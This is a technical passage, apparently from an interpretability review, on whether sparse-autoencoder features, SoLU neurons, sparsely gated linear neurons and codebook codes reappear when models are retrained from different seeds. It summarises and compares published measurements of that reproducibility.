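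Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero, and found that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than removing the others. They describe the comparison as removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, with minimal effect. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 could do without nearly all of its neurons, so it seems likelier that they removed a control group about the same size as the universal group. The damage from removing universal neurons was also far greater in the first layer than in deeper ones, so the overall result may reflect that layer more than universal neurons in general.

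### Fitting a second SAE to the same model

An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists how active each feature is and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each feature therefore has two directions: an encoder direction that determines when it is active, and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The number of features is the dictionary size. ReLU SAEs keep most features inactive by adding a penalty on total activation (an L1 penalty) to the training loss. TopK SAEs simply keep the k most active features for each token and set the rest to zero.

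Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

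Fitting more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Someone who had fitted only that other SAE might never have found the citation feature.

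The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as k rose, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This fits earlier work. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ReLU SAEs fitted to GPT-2 small from different seeds learned similar features.

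Braun and colleagues also found an exception when they trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's output, without requiring them to reproduce the activations at the layer where they were inserted. These SAEs learned quite different features from each seed. The features were consistent across seeds again when the training loss also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the original ones. Many sets of features can evidently produce the same predictions. By-design models usually learn by predicting text, with no fixed activations to reproduce, so they are more like the SAEs that disagreed. The comparison is loose, though, because Braun and colleagues kept the language model frozen.

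### Stable and unstable features

Comparing two SAEs shows how many features recur but says little about which ones recur reliably. For that, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used the 96 GPT-2 SAEs described in the previous section, all TopK SAEs with 16,384 features. The researchers picked one SAE and estimated each feature's reappearance probability:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine ≥ 0.7 to feature i) / 95

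A feature counted as stable if it appeared in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs (p̂ ≥ 0.95) and as unstable if it appeared in at most four (p̂ ≤ 0.05). About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between.

The stable features contributed most to the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers removed randomly chosen features from it, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-token loss, while removing the stable ones worsened both much more. So a plain count of recurring features understates how much of the SAE's useful content recurs. The same could be true of neurons or codes in a by-design model, and a comparison that weighted each unit by its effect would be more informative than the percentage of units that recur.

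Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. They mentioned phrases 4% of the time for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that unstable features share structure across SAEs and are not just noise. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features in other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. The SAEs seem to find roughly the same region of activation space and divide it up differently.

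The researchers showed how this could happen using synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features independent directions and placed another 20 in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but the individual features within it reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The results for GPT-2 are less clear than in this example. Its unstable features spread over an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, that is 450 to 500 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so some overlap between such subspaces is unsurprising. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

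The type of SAE made a considerable difference. These results are for the same GPT-2 layer and the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

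HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The more stable SAEs in the table tend to reconstruct the activations less well, but a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features explained as much variance (90.2%) as a TopK SAE with 80 and had about a third as many unstable features. The researchers built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across many runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

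More training reduced the instability without removing it. The unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The most useful control repeated the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, which suggests that stability in the trained model depends on something the model learned. SAEs fitted to the random model could still get high automated interpretability scores, so those scores do not reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one.

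Fitting 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, and training 96 language models would take far more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single SAE predicted which features would recur. Their AUROC was 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with an AUROC of 0.610 for activation frequency alone. If similar statistics worked for neurons or codes, developers could roughly estimate their stability from one training run, but somebody would first have to retrain enough by-design models to check the predictions.

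### Why the percentages can't be compared

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report far lower agreement than any of the studies above. They fitted TopK SAEs to three language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, before and after pruning (setting some of the weights to zero). Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs fitted to the same model with different seeds.

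| Study | Dictionary size | Distinct training tokens | A feature counts if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | encoder and decoder matchings agree, both cosines ≥ 0.7 | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | it has a match at cosine ≥ 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Borobia and colleagues, three models | 8 × the model's width | 1.5 million | it is a mutual nearest neighbour at cosine ≥ 0.7 | 1.1–3.9% |

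All three studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the threshold can't explain the gap. Mutual matching is stricter than taking the best match, but one-to-one matching barely changed the result for GPT-2, as discussed in the previous section. The gap most likely comes from differences in training. Borobia and colleagues trained on 1.5 million tokens for dozens of passes, while the GPT-2 study used more than 600 times as many tokens and Paulo and Belrose used more than 5,000 times as many. Borobia and colleagues' percentages therefore probably reflect undertraining more than the reproducibility of SAEs in general.

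Even for one pair of SAEs, the share of features that match can depend heavily on the matching rule. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. With 50 million tokens instead of 5 million, the figures rose to 83.5% and 28.9%. The looser rule, which has no cosine threshold, can pair features that have little in common. In one example with moderate cosines, a feature for medical words was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

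Feature stability also depends on sparsity. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256. Paulo and Belrose found that a larger dictionary also lowers the overlap, so percentages from dictionaries of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Studies differ in which features they count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes features that collapsed during training, which can raise the reported share of reproducible features even if the remaining features are unchanged.

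Some reported scores aren't percentages of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and they show that TopK SAEs can reach 0.80, measured as the average similarity between matched features. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair scored 0.8, in which case all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7, or that 60% scored 1.0 and the rest 0.5, in which case only 60% would pass. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead compares the overall geometry of two sets of features, and reports an average of 0.376 for two SAE seeds on Pythia-70M, which can't be converted into a percentage of shared features.

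Shared starting weights can distort the results in the other direction. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, and warned that this probably helped another team match features between layers. Ghosh and colleagues' study may have the same problem. Two of their three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among tens of thousands of features unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

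Shared initial weights could also explain the most striking result from Borobia and colleagues, that features matched far better between a model and a lightly pruned version of it (50% to 80%) than between two SAEs fitted to the same unpruned model (less than 4%). They used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, so both SAEs may have begun with the same directions and kept many of them. They also found that rare features survived pruning much better than common ones (76% against 15% in one case), and attribute this to rare features depending on more specialised weights. Shared initial weights would produce the same pattern, since a feature that is seldom active receives few updates and stays near its starting point. By contrast, among the 96 GPT-2 SAEs, which started from different seeds, the unstable features were the rarer ones.

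### When the SAE changes and when the model changes

In nearly all of these SAE studies, the language model stays fixed, so if one SAE has a feature for Supreme Court citations and another doesn't, the difference must come from the SAEs. This casts doubt on whether the citation feature is one of the model's own parts or only one of several reasonable ways to describe its activations. Paulo and Belrose draw this conclusion about SAE features in general, and recommend treating them as a useful decomposition instead of a list of the features the model uses.

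Retraining a by-design model changes the model itself. Suppose one codebook model has a single code for months of the year, and a retrained version has separate codes for summer and winter months. Each model computes its predictions using its own codes, so both sets of codes can correctly describe the models they belong to. Such differences show only that the models work differently, not that either description is wrong.

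Belonging to the model is a fairly weak criterion for a good unit of explanation, though. The 95% or more of GPT-2 neurons that fail the universality test also meet it, and most researchers would not call them good units of explanation.

Two SAEs might learn the same features because the model contains them, but also because the SAE's training objective favours certain solutions or because both SAEs saw the same text. Braun and colleagues worry that ordinary SAEs learn the structure of the dataset more than the workings of the network. There is some evidence against this for TopK SAEs, since the same fitting procedure no longer gave stable features when applied to the GPT-2 with random weights. Retrained versions of a by-design model might similarly agree because the architecture forces them to.

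### Retraining both the model and the SAE

Retraining the language model and then fitting a new SAE comes closest to testing the by-design question, but any disagreement between features could come from either step. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by also refitting the SAE on an unchanged model. They fitted ReLU SAEs to every layer of Pythia-160M and, for each feature, found the highest correlation with any feature in the comparison SAEs over a million tokens. Because this method compares activations on the same text, it works even if the two models' residual streams are rotated relative to each other.

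| What changed | ReLU SAEs, 160M | TopK SAEs, 160M |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.806 | 0.726 |
| Model seed, with a new SAE | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Model architecture, with a new SAE | 0.681 | 0.643 |

The last row compares Pythia with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads. Random SAEs almost never averaged above 0.196.

Refitting the SAE accounts for most of the shortfall from perfect agreement. Refitting the ReLU SAE alone lowered the average correlation from 1 to 0.806, and retraining the model lowered it by another 0.081, to 0.725. On the previous section's rescaling, with 0.196 as chance and 0.806 as the ceiling, the retrained model scores about 0.87. By that measure, a retrained Pythia has largely the same SAE features, at least as far as SAEs can detect. This is far more encouraging than the 1–5% figure for neurons, although that figure is a share above a threshold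 and this one is based on an average correlation.

Correlations also vary considerably around the average. Wang and colleagues found that the features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, such as a feature for a single token. Features with broader themes typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. A feature for "more or less" is therefore easier to recover than one for a state of being, but the broader features are often the ones people would most like to reuse.

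At 2.8 billion parameters, the averages rose to 0.878 when only the SAE was new and 0.847 when the model was also different. But the different model was Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release of the same model, which may not be equivalent to retraining with a new seed. The PolyPythias models from van der Wal and colleagues would let researchers repeat the comparison at smaller sizes with more than one retrained model.

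Outside language, *PhysSAE* (2026) studied neural networks that solve physics equations, retraining both the networks and their SAEs. The SAE features matched poorly between SAE seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but causal effects were localised to a similar degree across network seeds. Evidently, a summary of how a network is organised can recur even if its individual features don't.

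Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in large language models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, they fitted linear maps between the residual streams of 11 models and used them to transfer a direction that makes a model refuse requests. With a map fitted only to ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding as few as 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data used to fit the map raised this to 102%. The models differed in size and developer as well as seed, so retrained models could have different individual units even when a simple linear map connects what they represent.

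By-design models don't need SAEs, so SAE fitting can't reduce the agreement between retrained copies. If their units recurred as reliably as the features underlying Pythia's SAEs appear to, their average best correlation should exceed the 0.725 that Wang and colleagues found for retrained models. But each Pythia feature could be matched with any of about 295,000 features across 12 layers. A by-design model with a few thousand neurons has far fewer candidates, so a high correlation is less likely to arise by chance, and the model would need its own chance baseline.

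## Do softmax linear units give the same neurons again?

No one appears to have published a comparison of softmax linear unit (SoLU) neurons between training seeds. SoLU would be the easiest by-design model to compare with an ordinary transformer, because its units are still MLP neurons and the same matching methods would work on both. There is good evidence that SoLU makes more neurons look readable, and some evidence that it hides other features. There are also reasonable arguments for two opposite predictions about retraining.

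### How SoLU favours a lone active neuron

Most transformers of SoLU's time used an activation function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. It acts on each neuron separately, and x · sigmoid(1.7x) is a close approximation, where the sigmoid is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

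SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Each neuron's value is multiplied by its softmax share, which depends on every other neuron in the layer. The table shows how a layer of eight neurons transforms two inputs. Both inputs have a length of 4, but one has a single large entry and the other is spread over four neurons.

| Stage | One large entry | Length | Four equal entries | Length |
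|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 |
| GELU | (4.00, then seven zeros) | 4.00 | (1.95 four times, then four zeros) | 3.91 |
| SoLU | (3.55, then seven zeros) | 3.55 | (0.44 four times, then four zeros) | 0.88 |
| SoLU, then LayerNorm | (2.65, then −0.38 seven times) | 2.83 | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 2.83 |

GELU treats the two inputs almost alike, but SoLU keeps most of the first and cuts the second to less than a quarter of its length. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its signal, while a feature stored as a pattern across several neurons loses most of it. Features with their own neurons also lose signal when they occur together. With four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0), halving both large values.

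### What layer normalisation puts back

Elhage and colleagues found that models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and that the gap was wider for larger models. They fixed this by adding layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after SoLU, which subtracts the mean across the layer's neurons and divides by their standard deviation. With that addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

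The last row of the table shows the catch. LayerNorm scales small vectors back up, so both inputs leave the layer with the same length, and the spread-out feature that SoLU had nearly removed gets through after all. The softmax denominator in fact has no effect on the model's output, because it divides every neuron in the layer by the same number and LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

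A SoLU model is therefore equivalent to one where each neuron has its own exponential curve. That curve still amplifies large values more than small ones (an input of 4 gives about 15 times the output of an input of 2), which may be why some features still end up on single neurons. But much of the suppression in the SoLU row depends on reading the activations before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did.

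"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that LayerNorm may let superposition back in through small activations. One researcher tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fit that pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, but the team had the same impression of a variety of other neurons.

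Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. First-tier features have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread across many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active. Elhage and colleagues think these spread-out features are essential to the model's performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and believe they understood the whole layer.

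### The rating experiment

To test whether SoLU neurons are easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues trained a SoLU model and an ordinary model at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and picked 60 random neurons from each model. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They usually saw 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

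In models of 1 to 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons, a gap far too large to be chance. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, and with only 60 neurons in each sample, that difference could easily be chance. They suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in a minute or two. They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the SoLU and ordinary models, so LayerNorm alone may account for part of the improvement.

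The ratings give little information about weak activations, where the hidden features would be. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least for designs that try to make strong activations cleaner. So the experiment shows that SoLU gives more neurons a clear main meaning, but not that this is their only meaning.

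### Which features get a neuron

Like GELU neurons, SoLU neurons form a privileged basis. Renumbering them leaves the model's output unchanged, because each neuron's softmax share moves with it, but rotating them would change it. (In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues computed the softmax and LayerNorm separately for groups of neurons, so there a renumbering must keep each group together.) Retraining a SoLU model should therefore scramble the neuron numbers just as it does in an ordinary transformer.

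Switching from GELU to SoLU changes the penalty for storing a feature across several neurons. The two inputs in the table are rotations of each other, and SoLU penalises the second much more than GELU does. This should affect which features line up with neurons. Whether retraining gives the same neurons depends on whether the same features line up each time.

There is a good argument that softmax linear units would give the same neurons again. Two runs see the same text, so the same features are common and useful in both. If softmax linear units make it harder for features to share neurons, training should tend to give these features neurons of their own, and more neurons should then have a counterpart in the other run. The readable neurons in GPT-2 were also the ones that tended to recur.

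Even so, the gain might be modest. Judging by the ratings, SoLU makes about 1.7 times as many neurons readable. If only readable neurons recur, and they recur as often as before, the share of neurons that recur would rise from the 1–5% that Gurnee and colleagues found in ordinary models to roughly 2–9%. Most SoLU neurons would recur only if SoLU also made readable neurons much more likely to recur.

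The opposite prediction is that SoLU doesn't make neurons more consistent across runs, because chance determines which features get a neuron during training. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, there are 10,000 equally useful features, and each run gives neurons to a random 1,000 of them. Every neuron would be perfectly interpretable, but a second run would give neurons to only 10% of the first run's features on average.

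Elhage and colleagues found that many early-layer neurons respond to a particular token in a particular language, such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. There are far more such combinations than neurons, so two runs could easily learn different ones. They also saw neurons split as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one had separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. If size can change how finely a model divides a feature, a new seed might too, though they did not test that.

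*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) offers some indirect support for the second prediction. It describes small transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to some of several sub-networks called experts. Replacing the GELU activation function with a similar one, SiLU, barely changed how closely the choice of expert tracked the type of operation in the task (0.253 and 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five seeds). The results also corresponded seed by seed, and the paper concludes that the initial weights, not the activation function, determine how experts specialise. But this is weak evidence about SoLU, because an expert is much larger than a neuron and neither GELU nor SiLU makes neurons suppress each other.

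Both predictions could be partly right. The most common features might get a neuron in every run while many rarer ones compete for the rest. The share of recurring neurons would then depend mainly on how many neurons go to the rarer features. The result would also depend on where researchers read the activations. Correlations computed before LayerNorm mostly reflect strong activations, so they could be high even if the spread-out features were completely different in the two runs.

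### What researchers have compared

The SoLU study does not compare models trained from different seeds. Apart from the splitting neurons, its closest evidence is that SoLU models contain neurons for famous people and geographic regions, much like those other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. This suggests that some families of neurons recur in very different models, but it does not show whether individual neurons do.

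Later work on public SoLU models has mostly studied neurons within a single model. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined a six-layer SoLU model with 18,432 neurons. For each neuron, a program took the passages that activated it most, cut text that made little difference, tried substitute words, and summarised the result as a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context they need. The program compared every pair of neurons and found 60 pairs whose graphs overlapped by more than 90% in both activating and context tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had identical graphs.

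These near-duplicates involve at most 120 neurons, under 1% of the total, so they would not distort a one-to-one matching between seeds much. Foote and colleagues suggest that the duplicates could come from superposition, or from training with dropout, which switches off random neurons and so could lead the model to keep spare copies of important features. They also found a neuron that responded to three unrelated phrases, in Dutch, English and Swedish, so some SoLU neurons have several meanings even when strongly active.

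The same program could compare models trained from two different seeds, since its graphs consist of tokens and both models would use the same vocabulary. It would work best in early layers. When Foote and colleagues used the graphs to predict activations on new passages, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false activations, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A mismatch between graphs in the last layer might therefore reflect poor graphs rather than different neurons.

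Some of the materials for a retraining study are already public. NeelNanda's *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code*, a four-layer SoLU model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, comes with its initial weights and checkpoints from training. Researchers could retrain it from the same initial weights with the data in a new order, then from new initial weights, to separate the effects of data order and initial weights. NeelNanda's *SoLU_1L128W_C4_Width_Scan* is a one-layer model from a series that varies the layer's width, so comparing models in that series would not isolate the effect of the seed.

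The missing experiment is to retrain matched SoLU and GELU models from several seeds and count the neurons that recur across seeds in each type. Anyone running it would have to check that every run trained properly, because a neuron could easily be absent from a failed run for reasons unrelated to how repeatable it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which concerns transformers designed for direct reading, reports eight runs with each of two other activation functions. All eight converged with softplus, but only five did with a sigmoid-based version.

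### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A newer design selects a few neurons for each token and switches the rest off entirely. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, calls it sgatlin, short for sparsely gated linear neurons. A small gating network scores all the available neurons and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. For a token vector z, the layer's output is

sgatlin(z) = Σᵢ gᵢ w_outᵢ (w_inᵢ · z)

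where the sum runs over the selected neurons, gᵢ is a neuron's gating weight, and w_inᵢ and w_outᵢ are the vectors it reads and writes. The full layer adds up several such sums, called channels. Schug's larger models have 16 channels with eight selected neurons each, so 128 neurons are active per token.

The neurons have no activation function, so once the gating network has set the gating weights, the layer is just a matrix. Schug calls that matrix a feedforward circuit, and the list of gating weights identifies it. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

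For the interpretability study, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and compared circuits by the cosine similarity of their gating weights. Circuits for characters' names clustered near circuits for pronouns, and the circuit for "dog" was close to circuits for other animals. The circuits nearest to the one for "wore" were still distant and had no obvious connection to it. Schug also replaced the gating weights for one noun with those for another in sentences such as "The turtle was slow". This only moderately shifted the model's prediction towards the other noun's adjective, which suggests that the circuits play some part in recalling facts.

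Schug does not compare seeds either, and individual neurons would be harder to compare in this model than in a SoLU model. The gating network arranges each channel's neurons in a grid and computes each neuron's score from one number for its row and another for its column. Reordering whole rows or columns does not change the output, but moving a single neuron changes when it is active. Because the neurons are linear, flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out does not change the output either. The sign of w_in · z is therefore arbitrary, and two matching neurons could have a correlation of −1.

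The neurons may also be less well defined than the circuits they form. If two neurons always had equal gating weights, only their combined matrix would affect the output, and many different pairs of neurons could produce that matrix. Gating weights vary from token to token, which limits the possible pairs, but Schug found that neurons in the same row or column tend to be active together. Retraining could therefore bring back similar circuits built from different neurons. One could test this without matching neurons by checking whether the same words have neighbouring circuits in both models. If "dog" were close to "kitten" in both, the models would share some organisation, even if no single neuron had come back.

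## Do codebook features give the same codes again?

Tamkin and colleagues do not compare codebooks trained from different seeds, and no later study appears to do so for a language model with codebooks built in. Codes would be convenient to compare because each one is either on or off, so there are no weak activations where other features could be hidden, as they may be in SoLU models. But this doesn't tell us whether another run would learn the same codes.

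### How a codebook replaces an activation

For each token, the model computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector a and every code in the codebook, keeps the k most similar codes, and passes on their sum:

a → Σ cᵢ, summed over the k codes with the highest cos(a, cᵢ)

Here is an invented case with four codes, k = 2 and a = (4, 1):

| Code | Vector | Cosine with (4, 1) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
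| c₁ | (2, 0) | 0.97 | yes |
| c₂ | (1, 1) | 0.86 | yes |
| c₃ | (0, 2) | 0.24 | no |
| c₄ | (−1, 1) | −0.51 | no |

The rest of the network receives (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1) instead of (4, 1). An activation of (5, 2) has the same two closest codes, so it also becomes (3, 1), and the difference between the two activations is lost to later layers. Four codes with k = 2 allow only six different outputs. With 10,000 codes and k = 8, a codebook can transmit about 91 bits per token, compared with 4,096 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at four bits each.

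The choice of codes is discrete, so changing a slightly from (4, 1) to (4.01, 1) doesn't change which codes the model picks. The gradient with respect to a is therefore zero, and earlier layers would learn nothing. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a standard trick that treats the codebook as if it had passed a on unchanged and copies the gradient at (3, 1) back to (4, 1). Among the codes, only the chosen c₁ and c₂ receive gradients. A second loss term pulls the output (3, 1) towards the input (4, 1) by adjusting only the codes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes can grow very long and make training unstable.

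Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook after each attention head, after each MLP block, or both. The residual stream itself stays continuous.

### A task with known states

The first experiment uses an artificial task where the right features are known in advance. A finite state machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each state to one of ten randomly chosen successors with equal probability. The training text is the machine's path written as a long string of digits, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1 8 0 0 3 9. To predict the next digit well, a transformer has to infer the machine's current state from the digits.

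A four-layer transformer without codebooks produced valid transitions 96.8% of the time. With codebooks on its attention heads and one active code per codebook (k = 1), it did so 96.4% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a stricter model in detail, which also had codebooks on the MLP blocks and used k = 1 throughout. Only 63.7% of its transitions were valid, though this was well above the 10% expected from guessing. Raising k to 128 increased the figure to 95.8% but left many more active codes to read.

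In the last three MLP layers of the stricter model, some codes are active on the second digit of a particular state, and others on a particular digit following a particular state. There are 100 possible features of the first kind and 686 of the second, but each layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each feature to have its own. On average, when a state code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time. The best neuron for the same state, with its threshold set to catch as many cases as the code did, reached 70.5%.

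Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the active MLP codes with codes for a different state, and the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, so the model evidently stores the state in several layers. A retrained model could store it in a different combination of layers, so a layer-by-layer comparison might miss codes that the model had learned again.

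### Codebooks in language models

The smaller language model has one layer and 21 million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. The larger one has 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Both have a codebook with k = 8 on every attention head. The codebooks raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66 in the small model and from 2.41 to 2.74 in the large one. The second increase is considerable, because it leaves the large model slightly worse than an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which reached 2.72.

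Individual codes respond to features such as months, names starting with B, or fire. Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for some of these features and found that codes matched them with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. They chose codes that already looked simple, which they acknowledge could slightly favour the codes. Codes aren't always active on the obvious word; one code for fighting is active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

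Activating codes also steers what the model writes. The share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when the researchers activated one football code in each relevant codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all the active codes in those codebooks. In the children's story model, activating dragon codes raised the share of texts mentioning dragons from 2.5% to 65%.

One model had 18 codes for football, spread over eight attention heads. There is no obvious reason to expect a second training run to divide the topic into the same 18.

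Tamkin and colleagues report that most codes in the single-layer models were comprehensible, but that many in larger models were not. In a blog post, they write that many codes in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance", but they hope that more effort or better training would help. The large model has 384 attention heads with 10,000 codes each, which makes nearly four million codes, far too many to inspect by hand. Anyone comparing two runs would therefore have to match codes automatically, which would at least include the codes that nobody can label.

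### Refitting the codebooks or retraining everything

All the main codebook models began as trained models without codebooks, but Tamkin and colleagues also tried starting from random weights:

| Model, with codebooks on attention heads | Starting point | Accuracy without codebooks | Accuracy with codebooks | With codebooks, from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine, 4 layers | transformer trained on the task | 96.8% | 96.4% | 52.4% |
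| Children's stories, 1 layer | pretrained 21M model | 59.3% | 57.9% | 55.7% |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Pythia-410M | 50.5% | 46.2% | 38.5% |

The first row gives the share of valid transitions, and the other rows give next-token accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues did not extensively tune the settings for the models trained from random weights, so those models could probably do better.

The easiest seed comparison would be to fit new codebooks to the same pretrained model. This would be a weak test, since the two sets of codes could agree just because the attention heads are the same. Disagreement would be more informative, because codes that don't recur when the base model stays fixed are unlikely to recur when it changes too.

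Training everything from random weights would be the strictest comparison, but doing so lowered performance on the state machine from 96% to 52%, so differences between runs might mostly reflect bad training. A better compromise is to retrain the base model from a new seed and then add codebooks. The PolyPythias collection already contains retrained models with 410 million parameters, so the base model retraining is already done for the largest codebook model.

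### Why codes could differ when the models behave alike

Codes, like neurons, have no fixed order. Rotating the activations and all the codes together changes every code vector but not the cosines between activations and codes, so the model still chooses the same codes. Codes from separately trained models should therefore be matched by when they are active, and their vectors compared only after alignment.

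Many codes are never active. In the strict state-machine model, each codebook had 10,000 codes, but the first MLP codebook used only 11, about one per digit. The next used 1,027, and no attention head used more than 3,071. Yet starting with fewer codes made accuracy worse, so the spare codes seem to help during training. Since only chosen codes receive gradients, a code that starts far from every activation may never move. Two runs that begin with the same random codebook could therefore end with thousands of identical codes that neither ever used. SAEs that share starting weights have a milder version of this problem.

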